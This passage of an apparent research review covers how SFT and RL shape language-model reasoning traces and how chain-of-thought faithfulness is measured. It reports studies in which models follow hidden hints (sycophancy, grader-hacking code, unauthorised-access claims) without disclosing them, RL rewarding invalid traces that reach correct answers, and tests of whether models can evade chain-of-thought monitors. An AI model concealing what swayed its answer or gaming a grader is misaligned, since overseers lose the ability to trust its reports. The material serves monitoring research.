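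Matsutani and colleagues repeated this for the number of connections each node had and for how often it lay on the shortest route between two others. Overall, RL made the decay about 2.5 times as steep, concentrating the reasoning in fewer kinds of step, while SFT reduced it to about a third, spreading the reasoning across more. The effects went in the same direction with 1,000 or 3,000 groups, with another distance measure and with another sentence encoder.

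Trace length could still account for some of the difference, because the SFT models wrote much longer responses, which have room for more kinds of sentences. The 1.5B and 7B base and RL models could also process only 4,096 tokens, compared with the general limit of 16,000.

Both methods made loops in the graph more common. Matsutani and colleagues interpret these loops as backtracking and verification, but each graph combines all 256 attempts at a problem, so a loop can form without any single trace going back. For example, one trace may go from A to C through B and another from A to C through D. The trained models also had similar proportions of these small loops despite large differences in accuracy, so the loops cannot explain why some performed better.

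### When fine-tuning removes the trace

All the SFT models discussed so far learned from examples that included reasoning. Many fine-tuning datasets contain only questions and answers, and training on them can stop a reasoning model from writing out its reasoning. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included short explanations but no separate reasoning traces. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and clearly separated from the answer, regardless of the quality of its reasoning.

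For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry responses with a valid trace fell to 0%, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Training would have looked successful to anyone who checked only accuracy. Counting errors in the traces might also have shown a large improvement, because there was no reasoning left to contain errors.

The loss spread to subjects outside the training data. By the end of training, Qwen3-8B produced valid traces in 60% of its responses to the GSM8K word problems, and its overall accuracy was 80%. Responses with valid traces were 98% accurate, which implies about 53% accuracy for the rest. Twist and colleagues suggest that the model could still reason well but did so less often. But the gap may overstate the benefit of a trace if the model omitted traces more often on harder problems.

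Developers can represent a missing reasoning trace with an empty pair of reasoning markers or with no markers, and this small formatting choice made a large difference to how often models kept their traces. Llama-R1-8B kept valid traces in 71% of chemistry responses with empty markers but in none without markers. Qwen3-8B, however, kept more of its GSM8K traces without markers.

Twist and colleagues also tried leaving the empty trace out of the SFT loss, so that the model could learn the answers without learning to skip the reasoning. This preserved many more traces in most of the models. Training on traces written by GPT-5 mini worked even better for Llama-R1-8B, which then produced valid traces almost every time. The same method failed for Olmo-3-7B, which often left its traces unfinished and produced valid ones in only 22% of GSM8K responses.

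## Altering the training traces to see what each method teaches

Twist and colleagues changed the format of their SFT examples and could attribute the loss of reasoning traces to that change. Comparing error counts before and after training gives weaker evidence about causes, because training changes many things at once. Other researchers have altered the reasoning inside the examples to test whether a model needs correct steps to learn.

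### Training on planted mistakes

Misra and colleagues, who sorted school-level arithmetic mistakes into six types, also planted those mistakes in solutions to GSM8K word problems. They used the solutions to fine-tune OLMo-2-1B, a base model with 1 billion parameters. A program altered one equation in a correct solution and recalculated everything after it. The researchers varied the type of mistake, its position (first or last equation) and the share of examples affected, from 10% to 100%. They also varied whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong. Including one trained on unaltered data, this produced 361 SFT models. They then trained each model with GRPO on the original questions, with rewards based on the correct answers.

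They also tried SFT on tiny datasets of three-line examples, each a single addition. In the wrong versions the sum was random, as in 655 + 115 = 26. Their main measure was pass@2:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT on correct solutions | 43.61% |
| SFT with every example altered (average) | 13.80% |
| GRPO alone | 35.00% |
| SFT on correct solutions, then GRPO | 60.71% |
| SFT with every example altered, then GRPO (average) | about 60% |
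| SFT on 8 correct three-line examples, then GRPO | 60.93% |
| SFT on 8 wrong three-line examples, then GRPO | 69.30% |

The worst SFT model solved almost no problems, but after GRPO, no model fine-tuned on altered solutions scored more than 1.83 points below the one fine-tuned on correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches a model how to lay out a response, and that the model finds reasoning that works during RL.

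Part of the "form" in this experiment is the answer format. The automatic check accepted only answers that followed a set marker, and GRPO without SFT produced poorly formatted traces, so the gap between 35.00% and 69.30% reflects both formatting and reasoning. With 32 attempts per problem, GRPO without SFT reached 80.1%, and the other methods scored less than 10 points higher.

The format of the training examples also affects the fall to 13.80%. Examples with a correct trace followed by a wrong answer did the most harm, and those with a wrong trace followed by the right answer did the least. Some SFT models may have reasoned well and then written a number that didn't match their reasoning, because their training examples had the same mismatch. GRPO could correct the mismatch without improving the reasoning.

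If only form mattered, the eight correct and eight wrong three-line examples should have produced similar results, because they had the same layout. The 8-point gap between them may be chance, since Misra and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their broader result is more secure. Eleven of the 12 three-line datasets led to higher final accuracy than any of the 361 GSM8K datasets. But the three-line datasets were also far smaller, with at most 256 examples against several thousand. Misra and colleagues suspect that long training on detailed solutions restricts what the model later explores. SFT on eight ordinary GSM8K solutions would help separate the effect of quantity from that of simplicity.

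They also found almost no correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO (r between −0.06 and 0.00). This adds little evidence, because the models that began with GSM8K solutions all ended at almost the same accuracy, so small random differences between runs could hide a real relationship.

Misra and colleagues tested one small model on one easy dataset, and RL always used clean questions and correct answers. On harder problems, a model damaged by SFT might never produce a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce. They also scored only final answers, so their results do not show that the traces became correct again. In the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to a model trained on traces from unrelated mazes. Its accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, but none of its correct solutions came with a valid trace.

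### Wrong content and broken order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested whether the order of the steps matters more than their content. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces from another reasoning model, then repeated the training with altered traces. They did not use RL. These are average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks:

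| SFT traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final worked solution kept | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

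The collapse to 2.7% shows that Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. A randomly chosen digit matches the original one time in ten, so replacing 70% of the digits leaves about 37% unchanged, while each of the nine wrong digits appears only about 7% of the time. SFT trains the model to match these frequencies, so the right digit can remain the most probable choice. Once every digit is random, the right digit is no more frequent than any other. Models can apparently tolerate a lot of wrong content as long as enough of the right content remains.

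The same explanation may apply to traces that reached wrong answers, since they can still contain many sound steps. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) likewise found no significant difference between SFT on only correct traces and SFT on a mix of correct and incorrect ones. The incorrect traces even helped on hard problems.

The maze results seem harder to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues, since a trace from another maze has no relevant content. But such a trace is still a complete search in the normal order, which shuffling would destroy. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace may help because it gives the model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the trace means. Consistent with this, when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. Every maze example also kept its correct final path, whereas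 Li and colleagues' worst model had no correct answers to learn from if their random digits extended to the final answers.

To prepare a model for RL, training traces sometimes need to show behaviors such as backtracking and checking, as well as a consistent layout. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. After the same RL, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%. Llama caught up when it was first fine-tuned on traces that included backtracking and checking, even when all those traces ended in wrong solutions. When it was first fine-tuned on traces of the same length filled with placeholder text, it stayed at 30–35%.

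Misra and colleagues needed only a one-line sum, while Gandhi and colleagues needed examples of searching. This is probably because the tasks differ. A GSM8K solution usually goes straight from one calculation to the next, whereas Countdown requires trying and abandoning combinations. "Form" can therefore mean an answer marker in one experiment and a way of solving problems in another.

### The pass@k dispute

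Whatever SFT supplies, RL has to work with solutions that the model already produces on some attempts. This raises the question of whether RL can add abilities or only make existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to answer it by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ succeed, the estimate for a smaller number of attempts $k$ is

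$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ all fail. If the true success rate $p$ is known, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose that RL raises a model's success rate on problem A from 30% to 90%, but lowers it on problem B from 3% to 0.1%. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts allowed | Before RL | After RL |
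|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 61.7% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 97.6% | 54.8% |

After RL, the model does clearly better than before when given one attempt, but clearly worse when given a hundred. Before RL, a hundred attempts almost always included a solution to problem B, but after RL they usually don't. With 10,000 attempts, the RL-trained model would still almost certainly find a solution.

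Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition problems and tested it on other problems from the same collection. Over 450 steps, its pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In a separate comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and an RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also already gave a high probability to the solutions that RL-trained models produced. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes models sample good solutions more efficiently but does not create new reasoning abilities.

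In contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B outperformed its base model at every $k$ tested. The field theory study started from this same distilled model, so even if RL added nothing new there, it was building on abilities the model had gained from earlier SFT.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

With enough attempts, a model can get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer to a given problem about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. This metric uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as successful only if both its trace and its answer are correct.

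They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-trained version, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge each trace several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up in ordinary pass@k, but the RL model kept a clear lead in CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. This advantage was much less apparent on the easier MATH-500 and AMC 2023 benchmarks, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

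Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing and checked traces by hand. On the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve, the base model had at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 problems and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The AIME sample is very small, and Yue and colleagues used different models from Wen and colleagues. But Wen and colleagues relied on a small judge model, and such models miss many errors in long traces. A judge that treats skipped steps as errors could also penalise a base model for terse writing.

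Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with a correct trace, $\alpha$ the chance that a correct trace leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the same chance for an incorrect trace, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of attempts, the expected advantages are

$$\text{correct trace: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{incorrect trace: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

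As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the average advantage is positive for correct traces and negative for incorrect ones. With $p_c = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the averages are +1.46 and −0.36. But an incorrect trace that reaches the right answer still gets +1.69, the same as a correct trace that does, and such traces make up 31% of all successes.

RL can therefore strengthen a faulty method even when the proof's assumption holds. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze model is an example, since its traces became less valid as its accuracy rose. On another set of test mazes, the share of attempts with an invalid trace but a correct path rose from about 11% to 50%, which accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that RL may reinforce incorrect reasoning when a model's existing biases happen to produce correct answers.

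### Results from 2026

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that RL taught nothing new. Standard RL trains mostly on problems that the model already solves at least occasionally. If one of eight training attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries.

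In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the benefit came early in training. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly attributes the losses to RL eliminating rare correct solutions to problems at the limit of the model's ability.

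The base model may already have been able to solve a problem that becomes "solvable" after training. If it solves the problem once in 500 attempts on average, there is a 60% chance that 256 attempts all fail. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment that updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such groups, so they gave each failure a reward of −1, which made the failed attempts less likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. RL can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves within 256 attempts, although the result does not show that the successful solutions were impossible before.

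*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) suggests that RL improves reliability. The study tested 13 published checkpoints on GSM8K, all from the RL training of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a later version of the model Misra and colleagues used. During training, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of 128.

Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic errors in the model's traces and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from its hidden states. For one error type, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at every stage. They infer that RL changed the model's final output without changing how it represents reasoning errors. But accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little improvement for a change in representation to explain. Also, the probe scores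 show only that the hidden states contain information about an error, not that the model uses it.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what counts as new. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) looked for 60 basic skills in the traces of agents that use a computer's command line. RL did not substantially add to the skills already visible after SFT, but it changed how the model selected and combined them. Combining skills can bring large gains. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model was tested on problems built by linking three others. It solved 40.27% of them when trained with ordinary RL and 69.39% when trained with RL on problems built from two. Yuan and colleagues got a similar result with the string functions discussed earlier.

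RL works less well when the model lacks a basic skill. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, practice on basic skills transferred only weakly to harder tasks that needed an operation absent from training. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) left a third of the basic skills out of RL and found that RL on the rest did not make up for the missing ones.

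### What a fall in factual errors can show

In the field theory study, the trained models made fewer factual errors in their failed attempts. They may have learned new physics or recalled familiar physics more reliably, but the drop in errors does not show which.

For RL, the starting model's traces could help settle the question. Woodward and colleagues have 100 of its attempts at each problem, enough to calculate pass@100 instead of pass@5. They could also search those attempts for particular facts. If the starting model correctly wrote that $\gamma^5$ squares to $\mathbb{I}$ in 40 of 100 attempts and the RL model did so in 90, RL would have made existing knowledge more reliable. If the statement never appeared in the starting model's attempts, that model might still know it, so the researchers would also need to ask for it directly.

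SFT could have taught the student new facts through the teacher's traces. To test this, researchers could replace a correct formula in those traces with a wrong one, as Misra and colleagues did with arithmetic, and train a second student on the altered traces. If the second student used the wrong formula on new problems, it would have learned that formula from SFT. If it still used the correct formula, it probably knew it already, and the original traces had improved something else.

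## Testing whether a model discloses what swayed its answer

Altering the training examples shows what a model learned from them. Altering the prompt can show whether a trace mentions something that changed the answer, the property called disclosure. Researchers usually do this with a hint test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue in the prompt that points to a different option, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
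3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the option in the cue.
4. Check whether the traces in those cases credit the cue.

The third step matters because a model that ignored a cue has nothing to disclose. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) found that the answer stayed correct despite the misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases. Many of those traces didn't mention the cue either, but that omission is much harder to interpret.

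### The score and the correction for chance

Let $a_u$ be the answer without the hint, $a_h$ the answer with it, and $h$ the option that the hint points to. The disclosure rate, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls hint verbalization faithfulness, is

$$D = \frac{\text{cases with } a_u \neq h,\ a_h = h \text{ and a trace that credits the hint}}{\text{cases with } a_u \neq h \text{ and } a_h = h}$$

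Some answers change when a cue is added to a prompt even though the cue did not sway them, because models sample tokens at random and react to small changes in a prompt. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that these effects changed about 1% to 5% of answers, while the cues it tested changed 10% to 30%. A model has no influence to disclose when the cue did not sway its answer, so counting these changes as failures to disclose makes the model look less open than it is.

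The usual correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. Let $p$ be the share of questions on which the answer moves to the hinted option, and $q$ the share on which it moves to some other option. With $n$ options, $n-2$ are neither the original answer nor the hinted one, so chance alone should send about $q/(n-2)$ of the answers to the hinted option. The share of switches that the hint really caused, and the corrected rate, are then

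$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p} \qquad D_{\text{corrected}} = \min\left(\frac{D}{\alpha},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 150 questions and to one of the other two options on 40. Chance explains about 20 of the 150 switches, so $\alpha$ is 130/150, or 0.87. If the model credits the hint in 52 of those 150 traces, the raw rate is 35% and the corrected rate is 40%.

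The even spread is a poor assumption when the hint points to the right answer. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without any hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included correct hints, the hints would have seemed to cause those 16 switches, and the formula would have attributed too few of them to chance.

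Careful design can avoid most of this problem. *CRoS* (2026) gives wrong hints on questions the model otherwise answers correctly, and makes the questions open-ended so that a guess is unlikely to match the hint. METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only those the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

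Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me*, they biased the prompts, for example by putting the right answers in the same position or by attributing an answer to an authority. These biases swayed models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They took questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and used six kinds of hint:

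| Hint | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A remark that the user, or a professor, thinks the answer is X |
| Consistency | An earlier turn in which the model has apparently already answered X |
| Visual pattern | Ten examples with a black square beside the chosen option, then a question with the square beside X |
| Metadata | A block of tags that lists X as the answer |
| Grader hacking | Code for a checking function that accepts only X |
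| Unethical information | A statement that the model has gained unauthorised access and that the answer is X |

According to *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Harder questions might explain some of the extra length, since they produce longer traces whether or not the model discloses anything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that disclosure rose to as much as 90% in some settings when models had a larger inference budget, and it attributes much of the nondisclosure to tight token limits. That explanation fits poorly with the finding that traces omitting the hint tended to be longer.

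*Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted wrong answer. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hint in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the Anthropic figure. *Lie to Me* used more explicit hints, such as describing the professor as an expert in the subject, and the provider may have served a different version of the model. METR also found that disclosure depended on how the prompt presented a clue. A disclosure rate for one set of hints is therefore weak evidence about the rate for another set, even for the same model.

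Anthropic reported that the test was no longer informative for some later models because those models so rarely followed hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 rerun by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this. All thirty models tested in the rerun still followed wrong hints to some extent. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely mentioned doing so, although the judge could read only summaries of their reasoning traces.

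Every model in the Redwood rerun disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap came from chance, since it narrowed to 19 points when the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. A model that follows a correct hint can also find a sound argument for the answer, which makes it harder to tell whether it still needed the hint.

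### The same traces under different judges

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me* in three ways. A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found disclosure in 74.4% of the traces. Sending the remaining traces to a panel of three language models raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every trace and found disclosure in 69.7%.

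The differences were much larger for some hints than for others:

| Hint | Patterns, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The pattern search accepts any mention of the hint, while Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on it. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion but argues for the same answer on other grounds can therefore count as disclosure under the pattern search but not under Sonnet's review. Only the pattern search found disclosure in 883 sycophancy cases, and only Sonnet found it in 2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.06 for the sycophancy cases.

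*Lie to Me* concluded from Sonnet's scores that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure. When the patterns and panel are used instead, sycophancy is the hint they acknowledge most. The two methods also rank the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the patterns and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

The choice between these standards depends on what the reader needs. A bare mention of the hint is enough to warn someone monitoring a model for outside influence, but someone studying why the answer was wrong also needs to know whether it depended on the hint. A trace may mention the professor and then give a faulty derivation as the reason for its answer. Du and colleagues' restart experiments showed that this kind of causal judgement is hard to make by reading the trace.

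In the Redwood rerun, two judge models disagreed about a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 worked through a contract law question, reached option B, and added "The metadata says answer is B, so that confirms". Claude 3 Opus judged that the answer depended on the hint, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it did not. Across the DeepSeek-R1 traces, however, the older judge found far less disclosure than the newer one, and its figure was close to Anthropic's original one. Part of R1's apparent improvement since 2025 may therefore come from the change of judge.

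### What the final answer leaves out

Many users see only the answer that follows a trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a keyword search looked for the hint separately in the trace and in the final answer, across 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
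| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Keywords appeared in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces but in none of its 819 final answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, only 19.6% of cases had keywords in the trace but not in the final answer.

The keyword search is crude. It can miss paraphrases, and it counts ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which could easily appear for other reasons. Traces are much longer than answers, so they probably contain more of these false matches, which would exaggerate the gap. A short answer also leaves out most of what was in the trace, so an omission is not necessarily an attempt to hide anything. Still, a gap of this size is good reason not to treat the explanation in a final answer as a substitute for the trace.

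### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Hint tests use artificial prompts, and a model might behave differently when nobody has tried to mislead it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden influences in ordinary questions. They built 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and filtered out pairs where the two questions could reasonably have the same answer. Each model then answered every question ten times.

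In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When the question was reversed, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. In 200 attempts at each version, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Either trace could pass as an honest attempt on its own, and the model didn't mention in either one that the order of the places had affected its answer.

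Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. That lean had to be towards the wrong answer on the version where the model was less accurate.

GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13.5% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The rates are low partly because the conditions are strict and would miss a bias that changed only a few answers in ten.

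The wording of a question may instead affect which facts a model recalls, and the model's reasoning from those facts may be faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues cannot rule this out. But they found that the models' hidden states partly predicted the bias before any reasoning began, and that some models kept the same facts in one version of a question but changed them in the other. These findings make justification after the fact more likely, though the test measures consistency in behaviour rather than the internal process.

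They also found that, on hard mathematics problems, models sometimes used a plainly illogical step to reach a correct answer and presented the result as proved. When shown the same step in a separate conversation, the model classified it as illogical. An analysis restricted to wrong answers, like that of the field theory study, would exclude these traces.

### When following the hint takes work

A model can follow a professor's suggestion in a single forward pass without writing anything about it, so its silence doesn't show that it could also hide a long chain of reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. According to Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Emmons and colleagues replaced the plain hint with a rule that the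 model had to work out. The Gemini models they tested often followed simple hints without mentioning them. The models followed complex hints only slightly more often than chance, and when they did, they often wrote out the calculation.

One such rule is $(X + D) \bmod 4$, where each letter stands for its place in the alphabet, counting A as 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to option C.

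METR tested the same idea with 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note in a software project that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also asked each model to decode the clues immediately, and classed a clue as needing a reasoning trace if the model was right no more than 1% of the time. In 21,272 rollouts with such clues, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed steps for decoding it.

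That result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. METR counted a trace as faithful if it showed every major step of the decoding, even if the model claimed that the numbers had come from a dream. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The generous definition is reasonable for monitoring, because the steps reveal the clue, but it is less useful to someone who wants to trust the model's stated reasons.

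METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the trace, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the rollouts that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. It still detected about 99% when the clues needed no reasoning, probably because a model that cannot solve a problem has trouble writing a convincing solution to it. The rollouts with clues used harder problems than those without, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart. The prompts also told the models to use the clues, so they had less reason to hide that they had done so.

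Dhoot and colleagues repeated the original experiment on eleven models from six families, using 60 questions per model that it could usually answer correctly. Their main measure was

$$\Delta = \text{share of hinted answers given without disclosure} - \text{share of hinted answers given with no hint}$$

For example, if a model gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint on 25% of questions, and gives the same answer on 5% when there is no hint, $\Delta$ is +0.20. For simple hints, $\Delta$ ranged from +0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron to +0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was near zero for most models and +0.05 for GPT-5.5. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at +0.17, but it received a different kind of complex hint from the others.

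A low $\Delta$ can mean that a model disclosed the hint or that it rarely followed it. Most models followed complex hints less often than simple ones, perhaps because they could not decode them or because reasoning made them less willing to defer. The result for Claude Opus 4.8 is more informative because the model still followed complex hints often and almost always disclosed them. The judge's question also changed, from whether the trace referred to the supplied answer for simple hints to whether it showed the calculation for complex ones. That change could explain some of the fall in silent following.

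A further experiment compared how well each model decoded five kinds of hint with and without a reasoning trace. The difference varied widely between models. On multi-digit multiplication, writing out the work raised Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by 44 to 56. One model may therefore need to write out its reasoning for a task that another can do without it.

Models usually wrote out the calculation even when they could have done it silently. The rate at which they followed a hint without disclosing it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type. The need to write out a calculation therefore cannot fully explain disclosure in these experiments. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made the models inclined to write out such steps, and they found that disclosure changed between the training stages of OLMo-3. If so, this is the propensity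 that Korbak and colleagues warn further training could remove.

### Bias that needs no written reasoning

The necessity argument gives little assurance that a trace will reveal simple biases. METR accepts that a trace may not reveal that a model considered an applicant's protected characteristics when reviewing a résumé, or that it agreed with a user to please them. Neither requires a calculation, and nor does the lean towards yes or no in Arcuschin and colleagues' experiments, which can make an answer wrong even when the prompt contains no hint.

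A trace that omits such an influence may still help produce the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that a hidden cue often nudges the reasoning as the model writes it, and that mentioning the cue may not help the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tested whether a hint can act through a trace that never mentions it. The researchers kept the prompt fixed, swapped in the trace the model had written under the hint, and measured how the answer's probability changed. They found that part of the hint's effect could pass through such a trace.

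Such an omission can mislead someone classifying errors as much as a false statement can. Suppose a wrong suggestion in the prompt leads a model to recall the wrong formula, which it then uses throughout its derivation. An annotator would record a factual error, and correcting the formula would fix the answer, but the trace would not show that the suggestion led to the mistake. An omission can also make a model's physics look better than it is. Some of the field theory training problems accidentally revealed part of their solutions, and a model could have used that information without mentioning it.

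Finding these influences requires comparing a model's answers to different prompts as well as reading its traces. To test a résumé screener for bias, for example, a researcher could change only the applicant's name, run both versions many times and compare the decisions. A consistent difference would reveal the bias even if every trace gave a legitimate reason for the decision.

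## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

Researchers test whether the answer depends on the written steps by altering the trace, keeping the prompt fixed, and seeing whether the answer changes. In a hint test, they instead change the prompt and check whether the trace mentions the change.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced most of the standard tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They altered traces in four ways:

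| Change to the trace | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for the answer at once | The missing steps mattered | The answer was already settled |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model used the faulty step | The model ignored the mistake, or noticed and corrected it |
| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | The exact wording mattered | The meaning was enough |
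| Replace the whole trace with dots | The words mattered | The model didn't need the words, though it may have used the extra tokens to compute |

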